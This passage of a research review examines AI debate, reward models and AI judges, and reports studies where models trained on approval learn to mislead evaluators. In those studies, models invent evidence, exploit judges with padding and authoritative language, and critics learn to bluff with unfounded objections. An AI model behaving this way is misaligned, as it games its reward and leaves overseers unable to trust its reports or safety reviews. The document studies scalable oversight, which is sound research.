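One of their examples shows how. In a story called "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the question is why. The wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. It has an excellent quotation in its favour, because Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The right answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, which he never says. A reader has to work it out from several events:

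1. Pashkov secretly pockets the Cubans' invoice for ammunition.
2. He leaves it on the front seat of a stolen car.
3. The authorities find the car and the invoice, and blame the Cubans.
4. The Cubans, now under arrest, say that "a fat little Russian" framed them.

In the debate between two people, the judge initially gave the right answer a 50 percent chance, then lowered it to 30 percent after the opening arguments. The judge then asked how the framing had worked. The debater defending the right answer explained the sequence and quoted the passage about the stolen car, and the judge finished at 99 percent. The opponent never answered this evidence.

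Another judge heard only from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Over 11 turns, the consultant kept returning to the line about the United States. When the judge asked what evidence the other side might use, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the invoice in the car. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something but still chose the wrong answer, with 60 percent confidence.

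When GPT-4 debated the same question, the copy defending the right answer described the planted invoice in its opening argument but quoted only the line that favoured its opponent. The judge was still 50 percent confident in the right answer after four rounds.

Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts because they were interesting, so they don't show how often a quotable line misleads a judge. But they suggest that an answer resting on several passages needs more time. The successful judge would have been wrong after one round, and in 25 percent of the study's wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped by then.

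### Absences, majorities and long chains of reasoning

Some claims have no supporting passage. One question in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer differs only in saying that the masters are bounty hunters. The argument for the right answer ends with "Bounty hunters are never mentioned in the story," which is a strong objection that no excerpt can demonstrate.

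Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story for bounty hunters, but a judge who can't see the story has to rely on whether the opponent quotes a mention of them. If the story did mention bounty hunters, the opponent could refute the objection with one quotation, so failing to produce one is evidence that the story doesn't mention them. Khan and colleagues encouraged this reasoning by telling debaters to point out when an opponent's argument lacked direct quotations.

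This doesn't work in a consultancy. Participants in Michael and colleagues' study noticed that a dishonest consultant, when asked for evidence against their answer, could say there was none. Neither that study nor Khan and colleagues' had a label for errors about absences, so the idea that quotation puts claims that something is absent at a disadvantage is inferred from how the debates work.

Quotations also convey proportions poorly. Suppose the bus report has an appendix of 300 comments from passengers. In 270, passengers say they would have taken the bus anyway, and in 30 they say the lower fare made the difference. If each debater has room for three quotations, the judge sees three comments on each side, all verified. The debater supported by 270 comments can state the totals, but the program can't verify a total that isn't written in the report.

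Questions about a story's mood are similar, since a gloomy story can contain several cheerful lines. Parrish and colleagues examined a sample of arguments and found that the two sides seemed more evenly matched on interpretive questions like these than on questions with a clear factual answer, where the wrong side was at a strong disadvantage. They suspected that interpretive questions were a large part of why debates about stories were so difficult.

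Long chains of reasoning can also make mistakes hard to locate. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates at OpenAI, mainly about physics, in which a dishonest debater could make an argument with many steps. Both debaters knew it was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Judges who learned to distrust long arguments for this reason would also reject some correct ones. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, but they warn that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition built up from many cases, may have no short justification.

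### Evidence outside a story

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge receives verified evidence. Without it, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story to support that answer, and the judge could not tell which story was real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly identifies the judge's ability to verify claims as the bottleneck in debates between AI systems. The quotation program does some of this verification for the judge.

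Other debates use looser checks or none. Rahman and colleagues told the debaters in their COVID-19 study to give a web address for any evidence they highlighted. With an address, a judge knows where to look, but the page itself may be wrong. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text and relied instead on the debaters being more capable than the judges.

Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Claims that are hard to support with quotations also need other tools. In the bus debate, a tool that totaled the passenger counts for each month of the past ten years would let the critic show that ridership rises every summer, even if the report contained no sentence to quote on the point.

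## How reward models and AI judges copy the preference

The judges in the quotation debates were mostly people, but most of the scores that train language models now come from other models. Reward models predict human ratings, and AI judges replace human raters. Either could reproduce, weaken or exaggerate people's response to how an argument is presented.

### How a feature gets undeserved credit

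In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person will choose one over the other. During training, each pair adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is largest when the rejected answer had a much higher score, and training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. The penalty is the same whether an answer's score came from the feature that made the person choose it or from a feature that merely came with it.

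Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a training set behind many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. Suppose these people cared only about accuracy, and accurate answers happened to contain more lists. A reward model that recognized accuracy perfectly would ignore lists, but one that couldn't recognize it at all would minimize its training loss by adding ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345), or 0.64 points, to the score of any answer with a list. Real reward models fall somewhere in between, and lists are much easier to detect than factual errors, so a model can learn to prefer lists even if none of the raters did.

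### Padding, jargon and vagueness

To compare models with people, Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. They had GPT-4o write pairs of matched answers in which one version had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves.

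People chose the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, while four reward models trained on Skywork chose it in 60.1 percent on average. The reward models chose the version with more jargon less than half the time, at 47.5 percent, but that was still more than twice the 20.9 percent for people. They chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did. Three general-purpose models used as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half for people.

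Two differences may explain why the human raters disliked extra length while arena voters favor longer answers. GPT-4o was told to lengthen each answer and change nothing else, so it probably added mostly padding. The raters also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them read more closely than arena voters do.

Across the five features, models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. Some disagreement is normal, since individual raters disagreed with the majority about 22 percent of the time, even though their own votes counted towards it.

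The training data explain part of the difference. When only one answer in a Skywork pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time, although they usually rejected jargon in the matched versions. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with expertise or detail that people value, and the reward models could have learned to reward the terms themselves. But length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same link with human choices in the training sample as in the matched versions, so a simple imbalance in the data doesn't explain why reward models favored padding more than people did.

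Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the altered version | Change in disagreement with people |
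|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction worked for vagueness and jargon, and the models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. For length, the models chose the longer version less often but agreed with people barely more than before. Added length was always a fault in the new pairs, whereas people had preferred the longer version about a third of the time, so a model could learn to score long answers lower in general without learning which ones are worse.

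### Stronger AI judges

More capable AI judges are harder to sway with padding. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless filler to answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32 percent of the small model's verdicts and 12 to 15 percent of MiniMax's.

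Some of the improvement may have little to do with verbosity. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 46.3 percent of the comparisons, worse than guessing, and almost any edit might change such a weak judge's verdicts. But the remaining 0.13 is large enough to matter if a model in training can pad every answer.

Asking an AI judge several times doesn't remove the problem either. When Yang, Hou and Yang asked Qwen3-1.7B for five verdicts and took the majority, accuracy rose only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

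Strong AI judges may give lower scores than people do to fluent text with weak content. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 debate speeches of about 600 words. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. Qwen-2.5-72B gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

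Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's speeches may flow better but have weaker arguments than speeches that a program pieced together from human-written arguments. Human and AI scores were closer for some of the pieced-together speeches, which fits the idea that people give more credit for flow than strong AI judges do. But the speeches also differed in many other ways, so confirming this would require comparing versions of the same speech that differ only in flow.

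### Non-native English and confident English

Sternlicht and colleagues compared different speeches, but other researchers have tested AI judges on the same content written in different styles of English. In *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, half of them accepted and half rejected. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native academic English. In another pair, one version stated the findings confidently and the other used many hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". Six AI reviewers scored each version separately. The table shows how often each version got the higher score, excluding ties.

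| AI reviewer | Native / non-native higher | Confident / hedged higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% |

All six reviewers significantly favoured the confident versions, and none significantly favoured native English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0 percent of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8 percent only in their hedged version.

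The effect of confidence seems to come mainly from reviewers penalizing heavy hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. Every reviewer scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered their scores with all three reviewers that Vasu and colleagues tested this way. A reviewer could reasonably take so many hedges as a sign of weaker evidence, so the lower scores may not be purely a response to style.

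The non-native versions were a mild test, because Vasu and colleagues deliberately kept grammatical errors out of them. Where a native version called something "no straightforward matter", the non-native one called it "difficult". Prose like the clumsy bus objection would be a much harder test. The AI reviewers could still tell the versions apart. When three of them were told to give substantial weight to style, they favoured the native versions by ratios between 2.2 and 6.8.

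In one experiment, AI graders gave lower marks to answers in rougher English. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, then reworded each one with grammar mistakes, informal language or non-native phrasing. One non-native answer in mathematics included "2x is becoming 8". Two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every version out of 10 after being explicitly told to ignore grammar and style.

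Non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by 1.35 points with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen. Informal language lowered them by 1.90 and 1.20, and grammar mistakes by only 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, almost none of the differences were statistically significant. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the graders relied less on style when they could verify the answer. That seems plausible, but the graders gave most mathematics answers close to full marks, which left little room for a difference. The essay results also come from only 20 questions, and rewriting a formal essay in slang can easily weaken its argument.

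AI judges may have learned some of these attitudes from people. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) reports that native speakers and six AI models rated learners' emails lower than native speakers' rewrites of the same emails. For both groups, the gap was largest for fluency and smallest for solidarity, or social closeness. We would expect this similarity if the models had absorbed human attitudes, but both groups could also have been responding to real differences in tone.

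Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is the closest thing an AI judge has to processing fluency. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested whether perplexity explains why most AI judges favour English when they compare answers in two languages. Perplexity was only slightly correlated with this preference, so the fluency account of human judgement probably doesn't carry over to AI judges in any simple way.

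### Dialect

Tests on African American English have mixed results, partly because researchers produce the matched versions of each text in different ways. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to translate 1,843 prompts and their answers from mainstream American English into African American English. All 17 reward models tested gave the mainstream answers higher scores, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models also agreed with human preferences 4 percentage points less often, on average, when the texts were in African American English.

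The results were different for 2,365 pairs, mostly posts from Twitter, in which people had written both versions. Six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no clear preference. With the rule-based translations, reward models might have been penalizing unnatural text as well as dialect, since speakers of the dialect rated one of the two translation tools only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written texts aren't a clean test either, because they had no prompts and weren't the kind of answer that reward models usually score.

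Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with mainstream English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning. The effects were at most 0.25 standard deviations. A developer couldn't correct these differences by adding a fixed bonus for dialect, because that would make some of the errors worse.

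### Checking a critic or summarizing it

An AI judge can also differ from a person in how it uses an argument before reaching a verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and defend its answers to a weaker AI judge. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model first decided whether it agreed with the answer, then argued for that view. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

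They also read samples of the judges' explanations to see whether each judge had worked through the problem itself. The table shows how often judges did so when they reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
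| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Critics helped the judges that checked the critics' claims. The other two judges often just summarized what the critic had said, and checked less than they had without a critic. With a simpler prompt, the benefit for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the instructions.

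In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe two typical cases. In one, the problem asked for a tree with n points whose branches had a given total size, s. The strong model's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tested n = 3 and s = 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

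In the other case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a neat table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for zero that it didn't have, and rejected the objection with high confidence. Someone reading only the table could have thought the judge had been careful.

Checking may not fully explain the difference. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to learn from it. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't vary the critics' wording, so it doesn't show whether a judge that checks claims would give a clumsy objection as much weight as a clear one.

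### Clearer arguments that persuaded less

The side whose arguments are rated clearer can still lose a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had them debate both sides. The models won more often when arguing for the side they had chosen, but their arguments for the other side got higher ratings for clarity and relevance.

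AI judges made all of these assessments. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates, while GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without seeing the whole exchange. The conflict could therefore come from differences between the two judges or from what each one read.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying often does in people. Another possible explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' views. When both sides wrote at the same time, its verdicts on a given question favored the same position 84.5 percent of the time, whichever models were debating. A debater arguing against a view the judge already held could lose even with the clearer argument.

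## Which arguments models learn to produce

A clear but wrong argument can lead an overseer to one wrong verdict. If a developer trains a model on that verdict, the model also becomes more likely to argue the same way again. The simplest way to select arguments by verdict, best-of-N sampling, involves no training. A model writes several drafts, a judge or reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the draft with the highest score.

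### The best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 objections to the bus report, and each one receives

score = a × substance + b × presentation

where a and b are the weights that the overseer gives to the two qualities. Both are in standard deviations from the average draft, follow bell curves and vary independently of each other. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft's lead comes from the two qualities in proportion to their weights:

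gain in substance = 1.77 × a ÷ √(a² + b²)

gain in presentation = 1.77 × b ÷ √(a² + b²)

An overseer who understands the subject might have a = 1 and b = 0.5. The winning draft is then 1.58 standard deviations better than average in substance and 0.79 better in presentation. If the overseer can barely see substance, so that a falls to 0.2 while b stays at 0.5, the gains become 0.66 in substance and 1.64 in presentation. Although this overseer likes good presentation no more than the first one does, presentation improves about twice as much because it now accounts for most of the difference between the drafts' scores.

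More drafts wouldn't restore the balance between the second overseer's two gains, because their ratio would stay the same. The best of 1,000 drafts is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which would make the gains 1.20 and 3.01.

Substance always improves in this example, but only because the two qualities are independent. If they have a correlation of r, the gain in substance is

1.77 × (a + rb) ÷ √(a² + b² + 2rab)

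The table shows the results for the overseer who can barely see substance.

| How the drafts vary | r | Gain in substance | Gain in presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-presented drafts tend to be sounder | 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.70 |
| The two qualities are unrelated | 0 | 0.66 | 1.64 |
| Well-presented drafts tend to be weaker | −0.5 | −0.20 | 1.62 |

In the last row, the overseer's choice is worse in substance than a draft picked at random. This happens whenever r is below −a/b, which is −0.4 here.

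The example has no opponent who could reply. It also treats presentation as a single quality and gives it the same weight in every draft, although a judge who likes some emphasis may dislike a lot of it. Selection only chooses among drafts the model already writes, whereas training changes the model, so later drafts may contain things the original model would never have written.

Training can also lead a model to drop a good argument. Suppose the model raises the point about summer ridership only in clumsy drafts, and the judge prefers other drafts. Training then makes the model less likely to mention summer ridership, because the training signal is the same whether the judge disliked the point or its wording.

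Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies oversight methods, ran this kind of selection with real models. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and a weaker model score them. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that scored best raised the share the judge accepted but lowered the share that were correct, as in the table's last row. On abstract puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The main experiments used only 28 questions, but they suggest that selecting for a judge's approval can raise or lower the same model's accuracy, depending on the task.

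### More approval without more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how people evaluate models after this kind of training. The study used two models, both small and old by current standards. One chose between two answers to questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the text in front of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table shows how training changed their judgements.

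| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories either way and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

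The story model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and people found the invented evidence more convincing.

But the experiment has serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the code cut the stories off so early that the model could not have worked out the right answer to 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models never saw the stories, and scored each argument knowing only the question and the two possible answers.

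Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full stories and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, where guessing would give 50. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to 50 percent but didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original setup. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

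The figures in the table are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. But the critique fits the best-of-16 example well. A reward model without access to the story gives substance almost no weight, so nearly all the improvement has to be in presentation. Giving it the story raises that weight. Chandna and colleagues call the original setup unrealistic for a developer's main training, which seems right. But an overseer who reads an AI agent's report without access to its sources is in much the same position as the reward model without the story.

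Later experiments with AI judges have found the same pattern with a better control. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on those verdicts. The required answer format deliberately left little room for reasoning, to keep accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose slightly and the judge became no more lenient. After training on its own verdicts, the model also gave wrong answers that fooled other judges more often. Three models from different companies all accepted 55 percent of these wrong answers, up from 44 percent before training.

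Zhou also shows that the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, since the excess can only come from accepting wrong answers. At 21 percent accuracy, the limit was 79 points and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason at length on similar problems and started at 84 percent accuracy, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 8.6. Judges therefore risk accepting the most wrong answers on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks where people most need help with checking.

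Better judges reduce the effect. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models in 12 pairings with different AI judges. Average accuracy rose by no more than four points in any pairing, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent as its accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, its acceptance rate rose only from 47 to 58 percent, and its accuracy ended where it began.

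Such an argument may contain only one small error, as in one of the answers that this larger judge accepted. The problem asks how many pictures three people drew in total. The answer correctly gives their individual counts as 5, 8 and 28 and explains each step in plain sentences, but it gives the sum as 31 instead of 41. Someone who checked whether the reasoning made sense but didn't redo the sum would approve it.

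### What an opponent changes

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to do that calculation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, compares models trained to debate with models trained as consultants. The models argued about QuALITY stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. The training signal for both kinds of model was the judge's confidence in the side the model defended, not which answer was right.

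The debaters and the consultants both learned to persuade the judge. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words than at the start. The consultants used 70 percent fewer quotations, though this change was barely statistically significant, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters but no more accurate with the trained consultants.

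Arnesen and colleagues then showed the same arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned some habits that worked only on the first judge, while the debaters had learned something that also worked on another judge. The debaters may have learned to give better evidence, but they could also have learned a style that persuaded both GPT-4 models.

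The opponent's replies seem to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77 percent of debates, and in 75 percent of cases where it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. With only one consultant, accuracy fell to 68 percent, so most of the benefit came from having both cases to compare. Better rebuttals might still help, since these debaters were small models and may have been bad at refutation.

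The Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic criticizes a solver's mathematics, used more capable models and ran longer. The researchers also trained a solver without a critic for comparison. That solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to use authoritative language and other tactics aimed at the judge. The judge's write-ups shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

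With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers produced 77.3 percent accuracy, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the difference between 72.6 and 77.3 percent. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

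These results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem. Even with the 150-word limit, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally still dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training produces critics that exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Word limits can leave a critic without enough space to explain a subtle mistake, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. The clear version of the bus objection takes 17 words, so no limit would affect it, but a critic who wants to show that a forecast rests on the wrong statistical model may need several hundred. A word limit therefore removes the advantage of length but gives an advantage to whichever side's point is quicker to make.

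The critic also became less honest as it learned to win. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It had learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It had also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, although this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. In that setup, letting the solver reply kept the judge accurate for longer, although the solver's replies also became more emphatic.

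In a further test, the researchers trained the critic using the true answers. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade. A critic that can recognize an error may therefore not learn to convince a judge of it.

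Debate training doesn't always keep the judge reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar project by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with unfounded objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how long it could reason. A solver can learn from a judge who is often wrong, as long as better solutions still win more often than worse ones. A developer who only wants the solver might accept that, but anyone who reads the critic's objections, for example in a safety review, would be reading a model trained to object whether or not anything was wrong.

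The experiments by Arcadia Alignment suggest that having a critic matters more than how persuasive the critic is. On the programming problems, adding a critic's comments undid the harm from selecting solutions for the judge's approval. Using the most effective of ten critiques instead of a typical one made no detectable difference. But choosing from ten critiques is mild selection pressure compared with full training, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

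Overall, opponents seem to push models towards evidence, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Opponents do this less reliably when one side can win on style alone.

### Does training favour concise prose?

Training can only make prose more concise or readable if the scores reward it, and the votes of ordinary users hardly do. Fradkin and colleagues' win rates for longer answers (60 percent for one standard deviation of extra length) and more readable ones (52 percent for the 90th percentile against the 10th) can be turned into Bradley-Terry weights. On a bell curve those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the weights are roughly

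length: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41 per standard deviation

readability: ln(0.52 ÷ 0.48) ÷ 2.56 = 0.03 per standard deviation

Length has about 13 times the weight of readability. In the best-of-16 example, gains are proportional to weights, so selecting on these votes would lengthen answers far more than it would clarify them. The ratio is rough because readability formulas measure clarity poorly and so probably understate clarity's weight.

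*A Long Way To Go* (2023) reports that in early RLHF experiments, reward models' scores correlated strongly with length and training consistently made answers longer.

The largest experiment with human audiences suggests that selecting for persuasiveness favors denser arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with models that tried to change their minds on political issues. In one condition, a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts at each turn. For open models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and added about one factual claim per conversation. For leading commercial models, it moved opinions by only about 0.6 extra points.

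Researchers gave models eight strategies for persuading people, and the strategies that led to more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made a larger share of their claims false. The participants were discussing their own political views and nobody had asked them to check the claims, so overseers might respond differently.

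Training affects the confidence of answers less consistently than their length. Hosking and colleagues' raters noticed fewer errors in assertive answers, so training on such ratings should encourage assertiveness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compares models before and after RLHF, found more unverified claims and empty rhetoric after training, along with higher evaluator satisfaction. But weasel words, which make a claim vaguer, also became more common. In a marketplace scenario, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8 percent, weasel words by 26.8 percent and unverified claims by 55.6 percent. Two other tests showed increases of about 4 to 10 percent. Vague claims may help a model because they give the evaluator nothing definite to reject.

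Some results don't fit a drift towards longer answers. The wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted were shorter after training than before. In one of Wang's pairings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were about as long as the others, at 186 and 183 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Both experiments used school mathematics problems, where short, tidy solutions are normal and padding might look odd.

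The evidence on readability itself comes from computer programs, which instead became harder to read after training. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programs written after training had more complicated logic and fewer separate, named parts. Evaluators struggled to follow them and relied on running a few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The reward for these programs depended only on simple tests, so nothing in training favoured readable code. Chandna and colleagues point out that the programs also had to fit within 384 tokens, which could encourage dense code.

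The closest evidence on quotation comes from Arnesen and colleagues, whose debaters learned to quote the story more, which is different from learning to write quotable sentences of their own. The debaters had a strong reason to quote, since the judge could see the text only through quotations. Consultants worked under the same restriction but apparently learned to quote less, so the value of a quotation seems to depend partly on whether an opponent is also quoting.

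None of these experiments measured whether training makes a model's prose easier to read or quote. Most used AI judges, and the human results concern approval or political opinions. The best-supported conclusion is that models learn whatever their scorer rewards, which has more often been length, emphasis or many claims than concise prose. Developers could test quotability by training debaters on human verdicts, then showing new readers one sentence from each debate and asking what it was meant to prove. If readers did better with sentences written after training than with earlier ones, the debaters would have learned to write more quotable arguments.

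### Where the mistakes end up

Training also affects which mistakes remain in a model's work. Bowkis and colleagues forecast that on tasks where there is no clear test of success and human judgement is systematically flawed, the remaining errors will mostly be ones reviewers tend to miss. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a larger one.

Suppose a batch of reports contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the obvious errors but only 10 percent of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind of error at the rate the reviewer catches it, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones would remain.

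| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

The reports have improved, and the reviewer misses fewer errors than before. But the reviewer now catches only about a third of the errors instead of three-quarters. Someone who knew the old catch rate and saw that the reviewer had caught nine errors would expect about three more to be hidden, when there are actually 17. The danger is that people will trust the review too much, which matters most when they use it to decide whether to release a system.

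Bowkis and colleagues think the real situation could be worse than a fixed set of subtle errors, because continued training could make mistakes harder and harder to spot. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't, so reviewers wouldn't know to look for them, and many reports written by copies of one model could share the same flaw. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in a safety assessment might come to light only after the unsafe system was in use.

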